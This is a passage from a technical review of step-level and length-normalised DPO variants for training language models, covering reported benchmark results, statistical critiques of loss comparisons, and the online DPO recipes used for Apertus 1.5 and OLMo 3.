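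The evidence for this is weak. With Qwen2-7B, accuracy on MATH rose from 54.8% to 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections, and to 55.8% when the model wrote its own. The MATH test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points. Lai and colleagues did not test corrections written by people.

Nobody has to write a solution, but labelling still takes a lot of work. For each pair, GPT-4 or a person must read one wrong solution and sometimes check the chosen step too, so 10,000 pairs take 10,000 to 20,000 readings, plus those that yield no usable pair. The labeller must also be reliable. The GPT-4 versions that Lai and colleagues list scored 64–73% on MATH, so some labels are probably wrong.

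### The 2024 results

The table shows accuracy before and after Step-DPO. The models marked SFT are base models that Lai and colleagues first fine-tuned on 299,000 solutions.

| Model | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL, 7B | 51.7 → 53.2 | 88.2 → 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT, 7B | 52.9 → 54.1 | 86.7 → 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
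| Qwen2-57B-SFT | 54.6 → 56.5 | 89.8 → 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

Larger SFT models gained more on MATH, from about 1 point at 7 billion parameters to 3 points at 72 billion. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused ability. The two Qwen2-72B models also gained about 3 points on Odyssey-MATH, a set of competition problems.

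In a comparison using only 5,000 pairs, standard DPO raised Qwen2-7B from 54.8% to 55.0% on MATH and Qwen2-72B from 61.7% to 62.5%, while Step-DPO raised them to 55.8% and 64.1%. Step-DPO's lead was 0.8 points on the small model, which could be chance, and 1.6 points on the large one.

Step-DPO assumes that a solution divides into steps, that a labeller can find the first wrong step, and that the mistake is confined to that step. School mathematics solutions with numbered steps fit these conditions well. Later work has tried to remove the labeller, choose the step differently, or apply the idea to less structured reasoning.

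### Full-Step-DPO: a reward for every step

Xu and colleagues replace GPT-4 with a reward model trained on the language model's own solutions. They sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step in a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A good opening step appears in many correct solutions, so its average label approximates the chance of success from that point. Producing the data took 8.5 GPU-hours. Simulating extra continuations from every step took far more compute and changed accuracy by only about a point.

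Their loss keeps DPO's gradient weight σ(−m) for the pair but multiplies the push on each step by its own weight. For step i of a rejected solution, with reward r_i between 0 and 1, the weight is

α_i = e^(−γ r_i) / Σ_j e^(−γ r_j)

In a chosen solution the minus signs disappear, so steps with higher rewards get more weight. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes the weights nearly equal. If a rejected solution has nine correct steps with a reward of 0.95 each and a wrong tenth step with a reward of 0.05, the tenth gets 15% of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weights. At this setting, Full-Step-DPO is much closer to DPO than to Step-DPO.

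The table gives accuracy on MATH, then GSM8K, for the four models they tested.

| | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-SFT | DeepSeekMath-SFT | Qwen2-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.2 / 77.7 | 32.6 / 78.5 | 51.7 / 86.4 | 53.9 / 88.3 |
| DPO | 24.8 / 70.7 | 23.4 / 62.3 | 51.7 / 87.3 | 20.0 / 27.3 |
| Step-DPO | 28.9 / 79.6 | 31.8 / 80.1 | 52.9 / 86.6 | 54.9 / 88.4 |
| Full-Step-DPO | 30.5 / 81.4 | 35.0 / 82.0 | 53.2 / 87.9 | 55.4 / 89.3 |

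Step-DPO's gains on MATH were about a point or less, in line with the original results for small models. Xu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they did not cover the sizes at which Step-DPO had gained most. Their DPO run on Qwen2-7B fell to 20.0% on MATH, whereas Lai and colleagues reported 55.0% from the same starting model. DPO's result evidently depends heavily on the data and settings.

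On two unfamiliar exams, Step-DPO scored below the starting model in five of eight comparisons, while Full-Step-DPO scored above it in seven. The exams have 272 and 385 questions, so most of these differences are within sampling error.

### GPO: the step that decides the outcome

A first-error pair covers only one branch of a problem. *CPL* (2024) criticises such pairs for covering too few of the possible reasoning paths. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes alternatives, including tree searches that score each step and tests that alter a step to see whether it caused the failure.

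*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of success after each step by sampling four continuations. The critical step is the one that raises this chance most. From there, the method samples one continuation that succeeds and one that fails, then trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. The shared opening cancels, as in Step-DPO, but the loss compares everything after the split, so the credit problem remains for the later steps.

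On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, GPO raised accuracy compared with DPO from 82.4% to 86.8% on 500 MATH problems, from 86.1% to 88.5% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 51.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge. Choosing the right step mattered, at least with PPO. On MATH, PPO reached about 80% both without restarts and when it restarted from a random step, but 88% when it restarted from the critical step.

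Yu and colleagues also showed 50 students five solutions, each with four candidate steps, and asked which step was most critical. Between 44% and 88% picked GPO's choice, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But the other three options were random steps, so the test was fairly easy. Preparing data for GPO took 1.8 times as long as for DPO.

### When the whole approach is wrong

A solution can also fail because its approach is unsuitable, even if its opening steps are all correct. Step-DPO keeps those steps, and so usually keeps the approach. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) introduces CU-DPO, which uses eight prompts to elicit different approaches to each problem, such as working backwards or using algebra. A language model scores the solutions from 0 to 1. The model being trained first learns to prefer the best approach to each of the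 others, then to prefer better solutions to worse ones that use the same approach.

The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of advanced mathematics problems.

| | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
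| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

CU-DPO beat Step-DPO on all seven models tested, and adding Step-DPO after CU-DPO helped every time. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the two methods fix different faults. When they split the problems by how much the choice of approach mattered, Step-DPO gained 2.1 points on the problems where the choice mattered most and 3.8 on the rest, while CU-DPO gained 10.4 and 6.2. But these were the 450 training problems, so the gains may partly reflect memorisation.

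The Step-DPO baseline was also weak, because its labels came from an automatic reward model, trained on the same 450 problems, rather than from GPT-4. The scores are questionable too, because each test set reportedly has 150 problems and the starting model gave one fixed answer to each, so it could score 64.0% or 64.7%, but not the reported 64.2%.

### Models that backtrack

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write traces of thousands of tokens that include failed attempts, corrections and restarts. The first wrong step in such a trace may not lead to a wrong answer, because the model can correct it later. Step-DPO's prompts also contain only correct steps, so Step-DPO does not train the model to recover from its mistakes.

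*Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) includes a trace that shows the difficulty with first-error labels. A model asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2 soon finds the right answer, 2220, then rechecks it at length. Its first list of three-digit candidates omits 202, an error it later corrects. A first-error label would probably mark a harmless slip like this one and miss the real fault, the model's failure to stop.

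Xiong and colleagues therefore judge a step by the chance that the model can still reach the right answer after it. A mistake that the model will later correct hardly lowers this chance, and a step that corrects an earlier mistake raises it. They sample two candidate next steps, estimate the chance for each from eight continuations, and keep the pair if one estimate is at least 1.5 times the other. They train on these pairs with the Step-DPO loss and sample new ones from the updated model, repeating this for four rounds.

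Eight continuations give a noisy estimate of how often a step leads to success. If two steps each succeed half the time and are compared by their success counts, the difference will pass the threshold in about half of cases, creating a false preference. These errors favour either step equally often, so they waste training more than they bias the model.

The table gives average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and logic. All the methods used the same training problems. The last column gives accuracy with a planner, a small added module that describes each step before the main model writes it.

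| | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Step-DPO with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 66.1 |

Step-DPO led DPO by 6 to 8 points, several times its lead in 2024. That makes sense if one label for a whole solution becomes less informative as solutions get longer. Step-DPO was about level with GRPO, but GRPO's training samples were limited to 4,096 tokens, half the limit for Step-DPO, which may have hurt GRPO on hard problems.

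Step-level training therefore seems to suit models that backtrack, provided the labels measure the chance of eventual success. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues compared such labels with first-error labels on the same traces, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Success-based labels also don't require a stronger model, but they take a lot of computation. A round of 3,000 problems, with four steps per problem, two candidates per step and eight continuations per candidate, requires about 190,000 continuations.

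## The losses compared under the same conditions

Nearly every variant of DPO beat standard DPO in the paper that introduced it. Those papers used different starting models, datasets and benchmarks, so their results cannot be used to rank the variants. The size of each reported gain also depends on how well the DPO baseline performed.

### Why a paper's own comparison is weak evidence

Tuning alone can produce larger differences than a change of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with standard DPO, varying only the learning rate and β. They rated the results in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting was 295 points ahead of the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons between them. DPO's whole gain over the SFT model was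 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

Good settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or datasets, so a baseline that borrows its settings may be far from its best. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) used the learning rate and β of the Zephyr recipe for both DPO and its proposed loss, so, as in the GAW-PO comparison, it is unclear which loss is better at its own best settings. *Explicit Preference Optimization* notes that KTO and SimPO each have an extra constant to tune, which gives them another way to fit a benchmark.

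For the 4B model, the best learning rate also depended on the benchmark. A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ worked best on tests of chat quality, while a rate five times as high worked best on tests with fixed answers. The DPO loss on held-out pairs predicted neither result well. Choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave a model about halfway between the best and the worst.

Most papers report one run per method, and single runs are noisy. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained the same 3B model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed, and the two runs scored 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. More runs do not remove a judge's bias towards long answers, and a second judge may share it. Mahadik and colleagues found that their two judges ranked the settings almost identically for models of 1.7B and above, but they note that this does not rule out a shared bias.

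### Twenty losses on one model

Li removed many of these differences with oxRL, a framework in which preference-training runs differ only in their loss. The main experiment trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each of 20 losses, on pairs made from the model's own answers to GSM8K's training problems. All runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and three passes through the data.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for standard DPO and nine of the other losses. ORPO has no reference model and adds a term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers. CPO also drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference from DPO at least as large as the one in the table if the loss actually performed the same as DPO.

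| | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6 | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 50.9 | 2.1 | +1.1 | 0.444 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7 | 1.9 | +1.0 | 0.492 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
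| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The ten losses missing from the table scored between 2.4 points above DPO and 8.1 points below it. One of them, RDPO, scored 3.0 points below DPO. Li describes it as a divergence penalty, so it is probably not rDPO, which corrects for flipped labels.

With 19 losses to compare against DPO, a few would look better by luck. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use standard DPO and that changing the loss is worth about 1 point.

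### What the experiment could detect

Five runs per loss are too few to support that conclusion. Suppose each loss has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is then

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) = 1.26 points

To be significant at a threshold of 0.0026, a difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors, which is 5.4 points, or about 5.8 points with DPO's actual standard deviation of 2.27. No loss gained that much, so the gains of 2 to 4 points that several losses showed could not have been significant.

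Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. In fact a loss that was truly 1 point better would pass the threshold about once in a hundred experiments, and an 80% chance requires a true gain of about 7 points. Detecting 1 point that reliably would take about 120 runs per loss:

2 × 2² × (3.01 + 0.84)² / 1² ≈ 119

Here 3.01 is the number of standard errors that matches the threshold of 0.0026 in a large sample, and 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours to train, so 2,400 would take about 720, which is feasible.

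The data are compatible with a useful gain from some variants. The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for DPO-Positive runs from 0.8 to 6.9 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings, would accept the results for both ORPO and DPO-Positive at a 10% limit but not at 5%.

A software fault makes the size of the noise uncertain. The component that shuffles the training data ignored the random seed, so runs that were meant to differ saw the data in the same order. DPO at 1.5B originally scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. Li found the fault afterwards and repeated five of the methods with three working seeds. But Li reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, all five runs ended with the same training loss, which should have produced identical scores. The reported scores for every loss have a standard deviation of at least 0.6. These two results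 conflict unless the scores come from later runs.

In the repeated runs, DPO's standard deviation was only 0.6 points, and all three IPO runs (52.0–52.5%) scored higher than all three DPO runs (48.2–49.6%). If the noise is really that small, IPO has a real advantage of about 3 points on this task.

### SimPO's settings

SimPO's last place probably reflects its settings. Its loss is

−log σ(β · log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − β · log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| − γ)

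where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a target margin. The chosen answer reaches the target when its average log-probability per token is γ/β higher than the rejected answer's. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the target gap was 5, which makes the average chosen token about 150 times as likely as the average rejected one. The settings tried in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which roughly follow the original SimPO paper, put β between 2 and 10 and γ between 1 and 3. Their target gaps are only 0.3 to 0.5.

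With Li's settings, the gradient weight is σ(0.5), or 0.62, for a pair with no gap and still 0.60 for a pair with a large gap of 1. The loss therefore weights pairs the model has already learned almost as heavily as new ones. Rafailov and colleagues saw a model degenerate when they trained it without DPO's weighting, and these settings come close to removing that weighting.

SimPO does much better when tuned. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used it to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on pairs in which a 3B model's answer was chosen over a 1.5B model's. After a search over four settings and two dataset sizes, the SimPO model averaged 62.4 on 11 tests, compared with 63.4 for DPO and about 57 for the SFT model. Most of the gap to DPO comes from one test, where SimPO scored 7.7 points lower.

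### What the set-up left untested

Li gave every other variant its published default settings as well. Many people would use the variants this way, but the results then depend on the defaults as much as on the losses.

The labels also had unusually few errors because a program could check the answers. Conservative and distributionally robust DPO therefore had little to correct, and both scored about a point higher than DPO. Any advantage they have appears on data with deliberately flipped labels. SPPO trained on the same fixed pairs as the other losses, so the experiment tested its squared loss but not the repeated sampling and judging that make it a self-play method.

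Training was probably too short to show differences between the losses. Each pass had 400 small batches and each update combined eight of them, for about 150 updates in all. While the margins are still close to 0, the gradients of DPO, IPO and conservative DPO differ only in overall size, which the optimiser largely cancels. The losses behave differently only once the margins spread out.

### Reversals at 7 billion parameters

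Li also compared a smaller group of methods across model sizes. The 1.5B scores below are averages from the repeated runs. At 7B, each method ran with two seeds under the faulty shuffling, so the two runs effectively count as one. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

| | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 7B, flexible scoring |
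|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | – | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Online reinforcement learning (SGRPO) | 58.0 | 26.6 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst method at 1.5B and the best at 7B, while SFT fell from the best of the five offline methods to the worst. Li attributes the reversal to model size rather than LoRA, because full training and LoRA gave similar results at 3B. This explanation is an inference, since nobody ran full training at 7B.

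The reversal depends heavily on how the benchmark scores answers. The standard, strict rule counts an answer only if it appears in the prescribed format. Under a flexible rule that accepts other formats, DPO is first at 7B and SimPO is fourth, barely ahead of SFT. SimPO's lead of 2.0 points under the strict rule is also less than 1.5 times the sampling error of the difference. Format had an even larger effect at 3B, where the starting model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one.

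The 1.5B models' scores on MATH differed by at most 0.54 points, less than the sampling error of a single score (about 0.6). Their averages on three tests of science questions and common sense were also within 0.5 points of one another and close to the starting model's 59.3%. The models trained only on GSM8K problems, so these results show that what they learned barely transferred, not that the losses would be equal on MATH if the models trained on it.

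### The gap to online reinforcement learning

SGRPO, a version of GRPO that limits each update token by token, beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K with a 1.5B model, using 2.8 GPU-hours compared with DPO's 0.33. With a 0.5B model, it scored 1.5 points below DPO and took almost 90 times as much computation. Li suggests that the 1.5B model solves enough problems to learn more from its own correct solutions.

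Online training did not guarantee good results. GSPO, which differs from SGRPO in how it groups tokens in the loss, reached 39.6% at 1.5B after one pass, and CISPO, another online method, fell to 5.2%. The choice of loss mattered more among the online methods than among most of the DPO variants. The 8.9-point difference also combines the effects of two changes, because SGRPO both uses a different loss and learns from fresh answers.

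Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google separated the two, perhaps unintentionally, by giving DPO new preferences throughout training in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025). They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. Each algorithm had three settings to tune, with three values each, chosen after talking to the methods' inventors. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, as judged by a 7B reward model.

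| Win rate (%) | Summaries | Helpful-harmless |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with fresh preferences | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO, a generalisation of DPO and IPO | 64 | 49 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |

DPO performed about as well as the reinforcement learning methods here, and it also matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments when the preference pairs were fresh enough. Much of the gap in Li's study may therefore come from using fixed pairs.

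Spangher and colleagues used only 200 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of about 3 points. GRPO's lead on summaries could therefore be due to chance, but IPO's 18-point deficit on the dialogue data is too large for that. They also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, they would shrink every gap between methods to 40% of its true size. The methods were tuned equally, but the range of learning rates may have been too narrow, since DPO did best at the lowest rate tried on all three tasks.

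### Rankings that depend on the starting model

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks. They trained on UltraFeedback, starting from three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, the same model after SFT, and an instruction-tuned model. Every method used the same learning rate and β = 0.1, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

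They conclude that KTO consistently did best, but an averaging error inflates its lead. After SFT, they report averages on seven reasoning tests of 68.8 for KTO and 65.6 for DPO. DPO's seven scores average 68.3, so KTO's lead on reasoning is about half a point. The 65.6 is the same as DPO's average on two question-answering tests.

Saeidi and colleagues found that all four methods got their best MT-Bench scores when trained on 1,000 to 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. A comparison that trains every method on all the data may therefore be measuring how well each one withstands overtraining.

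*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test on writing product reviews in a particular user's style. The metric was ROUGE-1, the word overlap with the user's real review. Standard DPO scored highest on both product categories, and the researchers chose it for the rest of their work.

The next table shows these results beside Li's. Each cell is a loss's score minus DPO's in the same experiment. ROUGE-1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

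| | IPO | KTO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, GSM8K, 1.5B, five runs | +2.6 | +0.7 | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Li, GSM8K, 7B | −2.5 | −3.6 | – | – |
| Saeidi, GSM8K, from the pretrained model | −16.2 | +6.1 | −1.8 | – |
| Saeidi, GSM8K, after SFT | +0.7 | +4.1 | −2.7 | – |
| Saeidi, GSM8K, from the instruction-tuned model | +4.5 | +4.7 | +4.9 | – |
| Spangher, summaries | 0 | −12 | – | – |
| Spangher, helpful-harmless | −18 | −10 | – | – |
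| Jin, film and TV reviews | −10.3 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Jin, music reviews | −21.1 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

No loss beats DPO in every test. IPO is the least predictable. It does slightly better than DPO in some tests and far worse in others, which may mean that its fixed target margin needs careful tuning for each task. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026), DPO on Mistral-7B averaged 24.3 on six tests, while SimPO, CPO and a token-weighted loss all averaged about 36. That gap probably comes from a faulty run or evaluation, because the DPO model scored close to random guessing on two multiple-choice tests but as well as the others on GSM8K. On a second model, DPO and the token-weighted loss were 0.3 points apart.

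Changing the training data can affect results more than all these differences between losses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, started with human preferences about Reddit summaries and tested Llama-3.1-8B on news articles. DPO's win rate against the reference summaries ranged from 38% to 79%, depending on the data used for SFT and preference training. When they trained on a larger model's summaries of news articles, the win rate was 83% for SFT alone and 79–83% for DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO, but the models' summaries became less varied. The judge that decided the wins agreed with human annotators on 62–80% of a sample from another task, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

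### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would tune every loss separately, with the same number of trials over the learning rate, β and the loss's own constants, and would choose the settings on problems that are not in the final test. The tuning need not use full training runs, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of a run was already enough to rank the settings usefully. If the final test compared five losses with DPO and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% probability would take about 24 runs per loss.

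Testing losses designed for wrong labels requires data with known errors, at several rates including zero. Some of the errors should be concentrated in particular kinds of pair, because randomly flipped labels are easier to handle. Testing DPO-Positive and similar losses requires both near-identical and ordinary pairs, as well as samples from the trained model to show where any lost probability went.

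When self-play methods are compared with DPO, DPO should get the same fresh samples and judge in every round, and a different, length-controlled judge should give the final scores. The test should run past the third round, where several methods peaked. For methods that weight tokens or steps, the extra models and labels should count towards the same computing budget. These methods should also be compared with a control that gives every rejected token a lower weight, because that change alone accounted for most of GAW-PO's protection against collapse.

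The reasoning variants need problems that the starting model solves sometimes but not nearly always, and a scoring rule that separates correct answers from correct formatting. GRPO should train on the same problems with the same number of samples. Otherwise, an advantage could come from either the loss or training on newer answers.

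## Standard, online and length-normalised DPO in recent open models

Teams that train whole models cannot wait for a fair test of every loss, but some publish the smaller tests behind their choices. The fullest account covers Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters released in October 2026 by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that corrects for answer length and one that samples new answers throughout training.

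### Length-normalised DPO

An answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. If training shifts the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 100-token answer changes by 1 and that of a 1,000-token answer by 10. Standard DPO therefore needs a much smaller change per token to reach a given margin on a long pair than on a short one. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer:

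**m = β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) / |y_w| − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) / |y_l|]**

The loss is still −log σ(m). SimPO also averages over tokens, but it drops the reference model.

Dividing by length in effect gives each answer its own β, equal to β/|y|. For a 500-token answer, a length-normalised β of 25 corresponds to 0.05 in standard DPO, so the β values of the two losses are not comparable.

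Normalisation also changes how likelihood displacement affects the loss. Suppose β is 5 and the worked pair has a chosen answer of 50 tokens and a rejected answer of 100. The margin is then 1.1 in outcome A and 0.5 in outcome B, so the loss is lower in A, where the chosen answer keeps its probability. If the lengths are swapped, the margins are 1.9 and 2.5, and the loss is lower in B. Since judges tend to prefer longer answers, the second case may be more common.

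Xu and colleagues ran their offline sweeps on the SFT version of the older Apertus 1.0 8B. For standard DPO, they tried 60 combinations of learning rate, β and batch size. The ten best had average scores within 0.5 points of one another, all with a β of 0.1 or less, and batch size made little difference. For length-normalised DPO, they fixed the batch size at 128 and tried about 20 combinations. With a larger β, they could use a higher learning rate. At the highest rate, 10⁻⁶, a β of 25 gave the best result of the sweep, while values of 5 or less did not beat the SFT model.

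The table compares the best run of each kind on the average of 16 tests and on five of them.

| | SFT model | Standard DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47.8 | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 58.9 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 67.3 | 68.8 |
| IFEval | 60.1 | 58.0 | 64.1 |
| ToxiGen (recognising hateful statements) | 78.5 | 64.4 | 73.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 5.1 | 37.7 | 30.2 |

Half of standard DPO's gain comes from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. On the other 15 tests, standard DPO gained 2.2 points on average and length-normalised DPO gained 4.2. The team ran more tuning trials for standard DPO, so tuning doesn't obviously explain the difference. But each setting has only one reported score, and the team picked the best settings using the same tests that the table shows.

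### Online DPO

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with answers from the model as it trains. Each step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample several answers to each from the current model.
2. Have a judge label pairs of these answers.
3. Update the model once with the DPO loss, then return to the first part with the new model.

SPIN and SPPO sample new answers once per round, after training on thousands of prompts, whereas online DPO samples them for every batch. Online DPO training of Apertus 1.5 8B took 948 steps with 256 prompts each. The model wrote 12 answers to every prompt, about 2.9 million in all. Qwen3.6-27B scored them for helpfulness, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed its preference pair.

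Xu and colleagues compared four approaches from the same SFT checkpoint of Apertus 1.5 8B. The offline run used length-normalised DPO with a β of 25. The online runs used a β of 0.1, and the mixture added 256 offline pairs to each online step. The team used the development tests to make decisions.

| | 33 development tests | 6 held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
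| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The combinations did best, but the final 8B model uses online DPO alone. When the team repeated the comparison on four later checkpoints, online DPO matched the mixture. They judged that the earlier gains did not justify the extra data and training stages.

Online DPO also made the model better at following precise instructions. The next table gives results for Apertus 1.5 8B on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a multi-turn, multilingual version. The reinforcement learning (RL) stage used programs that check whether an answer meets each constraint.

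| | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RL | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RL, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Training with a judge that scored only helpfulness thus raised IFEval scores as much as RL with exact checks did. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to training on the model's own answers, but their offline and online runs also differ in the judge, the loss and the learning rate, so the table cannot show whether that was the cause.

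A bug also affected the learning-rate sweep for online DPO. Answers came from the starting model instead of the current one, so those runs were not really online. The best of them still gained 4.4 points over the SFT model, compared with 3.7 for offline DPO. The team fixed the bug but kept the learning rate chosen from the sweep.

Online DPO trains on fresh answers, but it can still harm a model when the judge is weak. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters, keeping the SFT model as a fixed reference. With a small, weak reward model as the judge, some trained models won over 90% of comparisons with the SFT model while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. They also tried choosing more informative pairs, using prompts on which the model was uncertain and answers with a wide gap in implied reward.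 Models trained this way won no more comparisons than models trained on randomly chosen pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though the method did prevent some collapses on the weakest model, Gemma-2B.

### The 70-billion-parameter recipe

The best online settings for the 8B model did not transfer to the larger one. In a trial on Apertus 1.0 70B, average answer length fell from 280 to 160 tokens, the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3 and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and raising β from 0.1 to at least 0.25 prevented these drops.

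Another problem for Apertus 1.5 70B was that its RL stage had already shortened its answers from 367 to 253 tokens. The table shows how each kind of DPO affected the model after that stage. Degenerate outputs are failures such as endless repetition.

| | RL checkpoint | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
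| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Offline DPO doubled both answer length and the chat score, so part of the chat gain may reflect the judge's bias towards long answers. Online DPO removed most of the degenerate outputs but left the answers short. The final recipe therefore uses length-normalised offline DPO (β = 25, learning rate 10⁻⁶), followed by online DPO (β = 0.1, learning rate 2.5 × 10⁻⁶). Preference training raised the development average from 55.3 to 61.2 for the 70B model and from 49.3 to 54.8 for the 8B model.

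The online stage for the 70B model used 144 nodes, nine times as many as the offline stage, but finished in under 12 hours. Only 8 answers were generated per prompt, instead of 12, to save computation.

### OLMo 3: a strong model's answers against a weak one's

OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a Think version that reasons at length and an Instruct version that answers directly. To train the Think models, the team gave each of 200,000 prompts to Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. They marked the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller one's as rejected, with no judge to compare them. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains this with delta learning, the idea that the gap in quality between two answers matters more than how good either is. For the Instruct models, the team added pairs labelled by a language-model judge.

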